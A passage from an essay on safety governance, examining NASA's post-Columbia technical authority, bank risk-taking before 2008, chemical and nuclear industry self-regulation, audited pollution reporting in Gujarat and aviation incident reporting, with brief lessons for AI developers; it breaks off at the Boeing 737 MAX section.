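The Rogers Commission had already recommended a stronger safety office, and NASA created one at headquarters. The Columbia board found that this office had no direct authority over the shuttle program, and that the program still funded much of the safety staff. The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority that headquarters would fund directly and that would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would own the engineering standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify that each shuttle was ready. Only the authority could waive a technical requirement, so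 Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint under this system.

NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior engineers outside the shuttle program. It later spread the authority among engineering and safety officials at its centers, who could take a dispute as far as the head of the agency. The arrangement depended on people who were sometimes new to their jobs. For example, NASA decided to launch the New Horizons probe after a rocket's fuel tank had failed, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, had started in the month of the failure (NASA, 2016).

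After Columbia, NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions without a loss before retiring the fleet in 2011. This record does not prove that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, a rate of about 1.8 percent. If the reforms had changed nothing, the chance of 22 successes in a row would still have been about 67 percent (0.982^22).

If the reforms had halved the risk, the chance of 22 successes in a row would have been about 82 percent. Someone who thought in 2005 that the reforms were equally likely to have halved the risk or done nothing should therefore have become only slightly more confident in them after those flights, going from 50 to 55 percent. NASA would have needed 168 successes in a row before the chance of such a streak with no reduction in risk fell below 5 percent. At its pace after 2005, that would have taken more than 45 years. The 1.8 percent is a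 rough estimate, since it rests on two accidents. NASA had completed 87 flights in a row between Challenger and Columbia, while some of its old habits were returning.

A count of successful flights also leaves out near-misses. On the first flight after the Columbia accident, in July 2005, a large piece of foam again came off the tank and happened to miss the shuttle. Charles Camarda, who was on board, later said, "We could have been the next accident," according to Bryant University. NASA had also redesigned parts of the tank and begun inspecting each shuttle in orbit, so any drop in risk could not be attributed to the technical authority alone.

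How NASA made its later decisions is more informative, though the evidence is mixed. NASA grounded the fleet for almost a year after the foam loss in 2005. In June 2006 Scolese and the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both opposed the next launch because more foam might break off. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. So the independent officials could not stop a launch alone, but the person who made the decision heard their objections in full, which did not happen in 1986. *NASA STS-119*, a chapter of the book *Judgment Calls*, describes the debate in February 2009 over whether to launch again after a valve had broken on the previous flight without causing harm. This time NASA treated the near-miss as a warning and postponed the flight for more tests.

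Similarly, a few years without a catastrophe are little evidence that an AI developer is safe. A record of the exceptions it has made to its own safety rules would be more informative, especially if it shows who approved each one and whether that person was also responsible for meeting the release date.

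## Banks before the 2008 crisis: when stopping alone is costly

In July 2007 Chuck Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, spoke to the *Financial Times* about loans for corporate buyouts. He said things would get complicated when the music stopped, but until then "you've got to get up and dance," and his bank was still dancing. *Time* reported that he didn't expect trouble in subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit) to stop this lending, because there was too much money around. In October Citigroup reported a 57 percent fall in quarterly profit. Prince lost his job a month later after another $11 billion in writedowns, and the US government ended up owning a third of the bank, according to CNN Money.

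Like many banks, Citigroup held large amounts of securities backed by risky mortgages and paid for them mostly with short-term borrowing. Prince told Congress in 2010 that its management "did not foresee what lay before us." A person can expect a boom to end without knowing when or how badly, so this need not contradict his 2007 remark, although Evans (2010), in *Then and now*, presented the two as if they conflicted. As The Independent pointed out, the words "got to" are the more instructive part of that remark. Prince implied that Citigroup had to keep lending because other banks were doing so, whereas NASA's managers kept flying because they believed the joint would hold.

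Rajan (2005) had described this pressure two years earlier in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* Rajan, then research director of the International Monetary Fund, presented his argument to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He said that bank managers in the 1950s and 1960s had little reason to gamble, because they earned mostly fixed salaries and faced little competition. By 2005, the pay of people who managed money depended on their returns, especially relative to their competitors', and they gained more from doing well than they lost from doing badly.

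Rajan thought this tempted managers to copy one another and to take tail risks, which bring a good income most of the time and a small chance of a severe loss. Periodic reports rarely reveal a tail risk, so the manager who takes it looks skillful. Copying protects managers because someone who holds the same investments as everyone else cannot fall far behind. During a boom, each habit encourages the other. Rajan thought a "catastrophic meltdown" was still unlikely but more likely than before. He did not predict that American mortgages would cause one, and he believed that on balance financial innovation had made the world much better off. A bank's directors could have used his paper to examine their bonus plan, but not to decide which assets to sell.

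### The penalty for leaving early

Suppose two banks each have a mortgage business that earns $300 million a quarter. Each quarter there is a 1 in 40 chance of a crash that would cost each bank $16 billion. The expected loss is $400 million a quarter, which is more than the business earns, so one of the banks closes its business.

Until the crash comes, that bank reports $300 million less profit than its rival every quarter. There is an 82 percent chance that two years will pass without a crash (0.975^8). If that happens, the cautious chief executive has to explain eight poor quarters, and the loss he has avoided does not appear in anyone's accounts. His best traders may leave for the bank that pays bigger bonuses. His board may replace him with someone who reopens the business shortly before the crash.

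This explanation holds only if investors cannot see the hidden risk. If they could, they would mark down the shares of the bank that kept lending, and the cautious bank would not have to justify its caution.

### Two payoff tables

How much a bank gains from caution over the whole cycle can also depend on what its rivals do. Suppose a crash is certain, and the table shows each bank's total profit in billions of dollars, with Bank A's figure first.

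| | B holds back | B keeps lending |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 3 |
| **A keeps lending** | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both banks hold back, the crash is mild and each makes $6 billion, compared with $3 billion each if both keep lending. A bank that holds back alone loses customers, and a severe crash still hurts it, so it makes only $1 billion. Its rival wins those customers but gains nothing from them, because so many of their loans go bad.

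This is a collective action problem, since both banks would be better off if both held back, but each loses by holding back alone. It is fairly mild because each bank does best by doing whatever the other does. Holding back is worthwhile if a bank thinks its rival is more than 40 percent likely to do the same, so the banks may keep lending only because they distrust each other. Public promises and a way to check them could be enough to get both to hold back, because a bank that broke its promise while the other kept its own would make $3 billion instead of $6 billion.

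Now suppose the customers of a cautious bank are good ones, so a rival that takes them makes $8 billion.

| | B holds back | B keeps lending |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A keeps lending** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Bank B now gains if A holds back, whatever B does. If B lends, it makes $8 billion instead of $3 billion, and if it holds back, it makes $6 billion instead of $1 billion. But B always makes $2 billion more by lending than by holding back, even if it is certain that A will hold back. B therefore has a reason to encourage A to stop and then carry on lending. Promises are no longer enough, and by checking, A can only find out that B has broken its promise.

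The remedy has to change the payoffs. Suppose a regulator imposes a $3 billion fine on any bank that keeps lending. If the other bank holds back, a bank then makes $5 billion by lending and $6 billion by holding back. If the other bank lends, it makes nothing by lending and $1 billion by holding back. Both banks therefore hold back, and neither pays the fine. The rule has to cover both banks, because if it covers only A, A holds back and makes $1 billion while B lends and makes $8 billion. Banks that expect to face the same choice many times may be able to do without a regulator. A bank that cheats by lending while the other holds back gains $2 billion once, but could lose $3 billion in every later round if the other stops cooperating. This works only if the banks can detect cheating quickly and care enough about future profits.

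The claim that a company cannot afford to stop alone, which Anthropic has also made about AI, is true in both tables, so we cannot infer from it which remedy would work. But a company that makes this claim should welcome a rule that stops everyone, since both banks prefer $6 billion to $3 billion. An executive who makes the claim but opposes a common rule may think the rule would not work, or may have another reason to continue.

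### Wrong together

Managers may also follow the crowd to protect their reputations. In a model that the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein proposed in 1990, employers cannot directly observe a manager's ability. Able managers tend to reach the same conclusion because they respond to the same real evidence, while the others are in effect guessing. Employers therefore take agreement as a sign of ability, even when everyone turns out to be wrong.

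Suppose half of all managers are able. The able ones share a single view of the market, which is right 70 percent of the time, and each of the others might as well toss a coin. An employer who knows this sees how two managers did and works out the chance that one of them is able:

| | The other manager was right | The other manager was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **This manager was right** | 64% | 47% |
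| **This manager was wrong** | 20% | 53% |

With these numbers, a manager ends up with a better reputation if he is wrong along with his colleague than if he is right alone. A manager who doubts the boom but goes along with his colleague ends up at 64 or 53 percent, compared with 47 or 20 percent if he acts on his doubts. The result depends on able managers making the same mistakes. If each had separate insights, a shared failure would be no excuse. Employers must also believe that managers follow their own judgment, because agreement reveals little once everyone is known to be copying.

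Kay (2008), in *Bankers, like gangs, just get carried away*, thought economists made too much of incentives. He accepted that they play some role, but noted that financial panics are older than both Wall Street bonuses and limited liability, and he read Prince's remark as a description of how groups behave. Bankers' concern for their reputations could explain some of those older panics, even without bonuses. But if Kay is right, a bank could reform its pay completely and still follow the crowd.

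### Did pay cause the failure?

Prince left with a $38 million pay package, according to Popik's *We have to dance until the music stops*. Packages like this led many people to blame the crisis on pay, because a chief executive who collects bonuses in good years and leaves rich after a bad one has good reason to gamble. Rajan had suggested, among other remedies, finding a way to make managers risk their own money.

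Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied 95 large US banks, including investment banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times his total pay for that year. Banks whose chief executives had the most to lose seem to have done worse in the crisis, the opposite of what we would expect if such stakes made people careful. The researchers measured how many dollars each chief executive stood to gain or lose when the share price moved. An increase of one standard deviation in that figure was associated with stock returns 9.6 percentage points lower in 2007 and 2008. Banks that relied more on options or cash bonuses did no worse than others.

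The chief executives also did not sell their shares before or during the crash, so they lost a great deal. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the most plausible explanation is that the executives took risks they expected shareholders to welcome. The researchers also raise the possibility that the executives feared losing their jobs if they did not grow their banks aggressively.

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) disputed this conclusion. A chief executive's losses in 2008 don't show whether the gamble was worth taking for him. Someone who sold $150 million of shares during the boom and lost $100 million in the crash would still be ahead, even if long-term shareholders were not. In *Financial crisis and bank executive incentive compensation* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2014), they therefore examined the share purchases and sales, salaries, bonuses and 2008 losses of chief executives at 14 of the largest US financial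 institutions from 2000 to 2008. They found that incentives from pay were correlated with excessive risk-taking.

The disagreement is partly about which years and which banks to study. Fahlenbrach and Stulz looked for share sales only in 2007 and 2008, when chief executives would have needed to anticipate the crash. Half of their banks had assets below $15.5 billion, and most were far smaller than Citigroup. Bhagat and Bolton included the boom years but studied only 14 companies, and a bank that favors risk may also choose pay that rewards it.

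Neither study supports the idea that owning shares makes bankers prudent. In *Did Executive Compensation Encourage Extreme Risk-Taking in Financial Institutions?*, Kogut and Harnal examined 117 financial firms between 1995 and 2008. They found that pay in shares and options raised the probability of default, while cash bonuses lowered it. Giving a chief executive more shares does not remove the incentive to gamble, because it gives them the same interests as other shareholders, who keep the profits if a gamble succeeds and may leave deposit insurers and taxpayers with part of the losses if it fails.

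### What bankers did with their own houses

Explanations that blame bankers' pay for the crisis usually assume that bankers knew they were gambling. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this assumption in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by looking at the homes that mid-level managers in securitization bought and sold for themselves. Securitization means packaging loans, such as mortgages, into securities for investors. A manager who expected house prices to collapse could have sold and rented, or at least put off buying a bigger house. Between 2004 and 2006 the average manager neither timed the market nor bought cautiously, and some groups increased their exposure to housing especially aggressively.

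In a 2012 draft, Cheng and colleagues reported little sign that these managers did better than people with no special knowledge of the market, but real estate lawyers did better than the managers. This suggests that a well-informed outsider could see some of the danger that people who handled mortgage securities every day had missed.

The managers made these choices before the crash and with their own money, so the choices are better evidence of what they believed than testimony given afterward. But the choices mainly reflect what they thought about house prices. A manager could have known that the loans behind a security were poor and still have trusted the market in his own neighborhood. The average could also hide a few people who knew. Pay may also have influenced what managers believed, since people whose income depends on a boom have little reason to look for its weaknesses.

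If most of these managers were sincere, the housing crash was not a predictable surprise for them, and deferring their bonuses would have done little to make them sell. A bank needed someone whose job was to doubt these managers and who had enough power to limit what they did.

### Banks that did hold back

Some firms did limit their losses. The main early comparison is the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), for which regulators reviewed a sample of large financial firms in autumn 2007. The New York Fed's *Senior Supervisors Group Issues Report on Risk Management Practices* (2008) states that seven agencies from five countries took part.

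Hedge Fund Law Report's *Senior Supervisors Group Issues Observations on Risk Management Practices* reports that the more successful firms shared information better across the firm, valued their assets more rigorously, managed their funding and capital well, and had risk managers who responded to events. Differences in practice mattered most in buyout lending, collateralized debt obligations (securities made from pools of other debts), and off-balance-sheet vehicles that held such assets.

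Sharing information mattered because a single bank could be exposed to subprime mortgages in several places. It might own some of the loans, have others in an off-balance-sheet vehicle, hold complex securities based on still others, and be owed money by firms that were also exposed. Each department could report a tolerable risk while nobody added up the total. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that senior managers at some firms had not realized how exposed their firms were.

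When the regulators judged the firms' practices, they already knew which firms had lost money, so hindsight may have made the survivors' practices look better than they were. The regulators published their findings in March 2008, six months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, so firms that had done well by then had not yet faced the worst of the crisis.

### Measuring a risk officer's power

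In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) ran a broader test that relied less on regulators' judgment. They used company filings to score risk management at 72 US bank holding companies for each year from 1994 to 2009. Together, these companies held 78 percent of the banking system's assets in 2007.

The score combines six facts. Four are about the chief risk officer, the executive in charge of risk across the whole bank: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether that person was among the bank's five highest-paid people, and how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience and whether it met more often than average. Ellul and Yerramilli weighted the facts using principal component analysis, a statistical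 method that finds the combination capturing the most variation among banks, so they did not have to decide which facts mattered most.

Extreme risk here means the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. For the typical bank this was 4.7 percent. Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had smaller falls during the crisis, fewer bad loans and higher profits. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, a score one standard deviation higher went with a modestly smaller average fall, between 4.1 and 4.4 percent instead of 4.7.

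Cautious banks might both avoid risk and respect their risk officers, without one causing the other. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent trait, such as a conservative culture, and the link remained. But a bank could also become more cautious in a particular year, and so cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. So they predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, which a bank becoming more cautious in 2005 could not have influenced. Higher predicted scores were also linked to lower risk.

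This makes it more likely that strong risk officers reduce risk, but does not prove it. Banks of similar size may have had something else in common that made them safer later, and Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that it is very difficult to separate cause from changing preferences. Banks that suffered the worst market losses in 1998, when Russia defaulted, did not strengthen their controls more than others afterwards, which suggests a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change. It is also unclear what the powerful risk officers did. At first, banks with higher scores seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed more fully for bank size.

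Their figures also bear on Prince's claim that a bank had to keep dancing. Outside the crisis years, banks with stronger risk management had neither higher nor lower stock returns than others, so investors do not seem to have punished them for it. Scoring high on risk management is not the same as leaving a market, but the result suggests that some caution cost less than the $1 billion outcome in the payoff tables implies. An AI developer might gain less from acting alone, because its pause does not protect anyone from a rival's model, whereas a bank that sold its mortgage securities in 2006 avoided losses on them whatever its rivals did.

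### When the law requires a risk officer

After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used the law as a natural experiment. It compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already complied, and banks just above each size limit with banks just below it. Risk fell across the industry after the law passed, but the paper found that neither the committee nor the officer reduced it. It also found weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased risk.

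This contradicts Ellul and Yerramilli less directly than it seems to. A bank could satisfy the law by appointing someone with the right title, but Ellul and Yerramilli's score also reflected that person's rank and pay. Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling would predict that some banks created the post to please regulators and left the power with the traders.

In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) also found that banks did not become less risky when the law made them set up a risk committee. Banks that had already chosen to have one were less prone to extreme losses, especially if its members knew a lot about risk, although their share prices were more volatile overall. The researchers also interviewed committee chairs and concluded that the committees actively monitored managers instead of approving whatever they proposed. But the tasks that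 regulators required left the committees less time for monitoring.

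## Which outside checks have worked in other industries

Balasubramanyan and colleagues found that banks did not become safer when the law made them appoint a risk officer, who is a bank employee. Industries with dangerous products have also tried checks by people outside the company. Nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, Indian factories have to hire pollution auditors, American pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, and employees sometimes take what they know to a regulator or a journalist. Some of these checks have worked well and others have done almost nothing, often because of details that seem minor, such as who pays the inspector.

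### A code without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care, which required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes on matters such as pollution and process safety.

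King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the association enforced little, an approach a member of its board called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution, so a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

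To see whether members cleaned up faster than other companies, King and Lenox used a federal register in which plants must report their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and product would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

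Companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, compared with about 2 for members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members were also getting cleaner. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But that test was weak, because it could detect an effect only from the few firms that joined or left after 1990.

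Comparing members with non-members can also mislead if companies that found it hard to cut pollution joined to get help or to look respectable. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. For each plant, they used conditions at the company's other plants to predict membership. Local pressure over a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey, for example, would give the company more reason to join but would not directly change what its Louisiana plant emits. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. Average pollution was falling by 4 percent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline.

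The exact figure depends on the method. In an earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used fewer plants and found that air pollution relative to plant size rose by 7 to 9 percent, but only in some versions of the analysis. The method also assumes that what a company learns from cleaning up one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up another. Still, neither team found that joining reduced pollution.

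The program did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69 percent reduction. A different method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. One explanation for the benefit is that an accident damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Even without penalties, a code that spreads good practice can help a company do what it already wants to do.

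### What outside certification added

The association first tried to answer its critics in 1996 by adding a voluntary review by industry peers, which did not examine emissions or compliance with the law. Two years later, campaigners phoned members' plants to ask for information that the program required them to share. Only 25 percent were willing and able to provide it, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). The association then made certification by accredited outside auditors compulsory from 2005, with first audits due by the end of 2007.

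Certification seems to have changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change. The version published in 2019 covered 821 plants and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used data on 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. These results do not rule out a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are too rare for a precise estimate.

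One reason for the disappointing result may be that certification did not require a company to reach any particular level of pollution. According to a 2013 draft of the emissions study by Vidovic and colleagues, a company instead had to show auditors that it had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. It could follow that system faithfully and still pollute heavily, which is the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell described. Certification may also have had little left to add, because by 2002 the law already required 75 percent of what Responsible Care had originally asked for, up from 13 percent in 1988.

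Certificates of this kind are sometimes useful. Vidovic and colleagues cite two of the more careful studies of ISO 14001, the international standard on which the association modeled its certification. Both found that certified plants cut pollution more than others. But those plants had sought certification voluntarily, like the banks that set up risk committees before the law required them.

### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

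The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 released little radiation, but it threatened the future of every company that ran a reactor. Before the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, calls this step unusual in a report on US nuclear safety, because the utilities gave an institute they oversaw the authority to pressure each of them.

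INPO sends a team of inspectors to each plant roughly every two years. Some are INPO staff, and others are operators and engineers on loan from other utilities, who know from experience where people cut corners. The team spends about two weeks watching people work and comparing what it sees with INPO's standards. It then briefs the utility's chief executive in person, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

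INPO shares the grades with the chief executives at a private annual meeting but keeps them from the public. An executive with a poor grade has to face colleagues who would suffer from an accident at his plant. In slides on why INPO works, its former chief executive James Ellis lists tough language, numerical grades, industry pressure and insurance rates among the ways it holds members to account.

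US nuclear operators have an unusually direct financial stake in safety. They insure their plants through a company they own together, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums, so a bad grade costs an operator money even without an accident. If an accident does more damage to the public than the plant's own insurance covers, federal law requires every operator in the country to contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million for each reactor it runs. Unlike the dairy's owners in the earlier example, who would have borne only a small part of the damage they risked, a nuclear operator can lose a great deal through another operator's mistake, so it has reason to want other operators inspected.

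INPO can also take its concerns about a plant past the company's executives, to the board or the NRC. In March 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a harsh report on the company's management, and the chairman and the president soon left. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

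US nuclear plants have improved a great deal since INPO began. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced around 90 percent since the early 2000s. No US power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, but this is weaker evidence for INPO's effect than it seems. Utilities founded INPO in response to that meltdown, so the period before INPO was bound to contain one.

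It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. All the operators joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note this difficulty for programs of this type. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and the utilities had their own reasons to run plants more reliably, since an idle reactor earns nothing. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power* lists self-regulation as one of four explanations, alongside industry leadership, safety culture and the role of first-line supervisors. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), even INPO's representative gives the utilities' staff most of the credit.

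INPO has missed serious problems too. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had been developing for years, but neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had caught it. Because INPO keeps its grades confidential, outsiders cannot easily check how often it is wrong. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more candid with inspectors, but the public has to trust the NRC to notice if INPO's inspectors become too lenient. The NRC also works closely with INPO, and the two jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) for an international safety convention.

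Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective*, makes the opposite complaint, that INPO pursues safety with no regard for cost. He says a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. If an organization's members all dread the same enormous claim, it may well spend too much to prevent it. A company that sells electricity in a protected market can afford this, and King and Lenox point out that regulation limited competition between utilities when INPO was establishing itself. A firm that could lose customers to a cheaper rival would find the same inspections harder to accept.

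That difference is becoming important as new companies enter the industry. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear startups are balking at joining. If they build reactors without joining, the older operators will share the damage from an accident at a plant they have no right to inspect.

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the co-chairman of the presidential commission on the spill said it might propose a similar body for oil drilling. He said this body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, not replace it (Claims Journal, 2010).

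### Who pays the auditor

Most private auditors work for the company they audit, which can replace them the next year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) shows how much this can matter, using a two-year randomized trial run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire a certified auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. Auditors could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, and doing one properly often cost more than that, so some auditors were probably making up at least part of their readings.

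The trial covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and put about half of them under a new system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineers from independent colleges re-tested 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers based auditors' pay on how closely their readings matched the re-tests. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

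In the factories that stayed under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates from boiler chimneys, 73 percent of the readings they reported fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, low enough to pass without looking odd. Under the new system, auditors falsely reported compliance about 80 percent less often.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions themselves and found that factories under the new system polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and at the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the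 legal limit hardly changed.

The regulator's habits explain that pattern. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Truthful audits reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on them, so owners of moderately dirty factories mostly carried on as before.

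The trial tested all the changes together, so it cannot show which one worked. Some evidence points to the accuracy bonus, because the pollution auditors reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. Auditors' reports on factories under the old system also became more accurate after someone re-tested one of their clients, which suggests the risk of exposure mattered. Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly where the new rules applied, even though the extra income was available to the whole firm.

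This last result is relevant to a psychological theory, which Bazerman helped develop, that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are involved in a client's interests. Some of the bias may be unconscious, but the firms in Gujarat could evidently report truthfully when they had a reason to.

The parts of the new system probably depended on one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor has 15 clients who each pay 24,000 rupees. If he truthfully reports a violation, he loses that client and drives away two more, which costs him 72,000 rupees. If the regulator re-tests one report in five and bans any auditor it catches lying, a lie has a 20 percent chance of losing him all 15 clients, who pay 360,000 rupees in total, so its expected cost is also 72,000. Re-testing alone therefore gives him no clear reason to be honest. If the regulator also assigns his clients, a truthful report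 no longer loses him business, and the same re-tests are enough to make lying the worse choice.

Responsible Care's certification did little to change the market for auditors. Duflo and colleagues list ISO 14001 among the systems in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Gujarat's auditors were also easier to check than most, because a second engineer could repeat a measurement at the same pipe and show whether the first had lied. It is harder to check an auditor who judges whether a company has a good safety culture or an adequate emergency plan.

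### Close calls in the air

Pilots and air traffic controllers notice many dangers that no inspector would see, but reporting them can mean admitting to a mistake. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

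The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975 and promised not to punish people who used it. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which runs no airline and cannot fine anyone, took over collecting the reports. Its analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read each report and may phone the sender with questions. They then return the part of the form with the sender's name, keep no copy, and remove details that could identify the people involved. They report urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them, and put many of the reports in a public database.

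A pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their license. The violation must have been unintentional, and the pilot must not have broken the rules in the previous five years. Crimes and accidents are excluded. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report small errors promptly, but they cannot use the system to escape the consequences of recklessness. NASA has received about two million reports.

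The reports cannot show how common a danger is, because people choose what to send in. Pilots may report flying at the wrong altitude more often than other errors because the FAA is likely to notice it and they want protection. The system is better at revealing that a hazard exists, such as a confusing chart or two runways that look alike from the air.

Airlines and regulators later began working on such hazards together. After two major crashes in 1996, the commission under Al Gore that described the weakness of airport security also called for an 80 percent cut in the rate of fatal airline accidents within ten years. The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to pursue it, and the team began work in 1998. Its members studied past accidents, estimated which changes would prevent the most deaths for a reasonable effort, and agreed to make them.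 The most important changes included devices that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The team later also used flight recordings and confidential reports to find problems before they caused a crash.

The team itself estimated that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. Some of this drop would have happened anyway, because flying had been getting safer for decades, newer aircraft were replacing old ones, and the FAA made the ground warning devices compulsory. The goal was also set during an unusually bad period, and accident rates tend to fall after such periods even if nobody does anything. But the improvement lasted. After a crash near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, US passenger airlines went almost 16 years without another major fatal crash.

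That run ended in January 2025, when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. National Transportation Safety Board investigators then found a pattern of close calls in records the FAA already had. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and airliners near that airport had come within about a mile of each other, and less than 400 feet apart vertically, 15,214 times. In 85 cases they had been much closer. The FAA had not moved the helicopter route despite these reasonably precise warnings. Collecting data on close calls does not ensure that anyone with authority will act on it.

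### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part of every new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees approve some of the work on its behalf. For years the FAA appointed these employees individually, and they reported to the agency. From 2009, under a newer arrangement, Boeing chose them and its own managers supervised them.

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had software that could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 a faulty reading set it off on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

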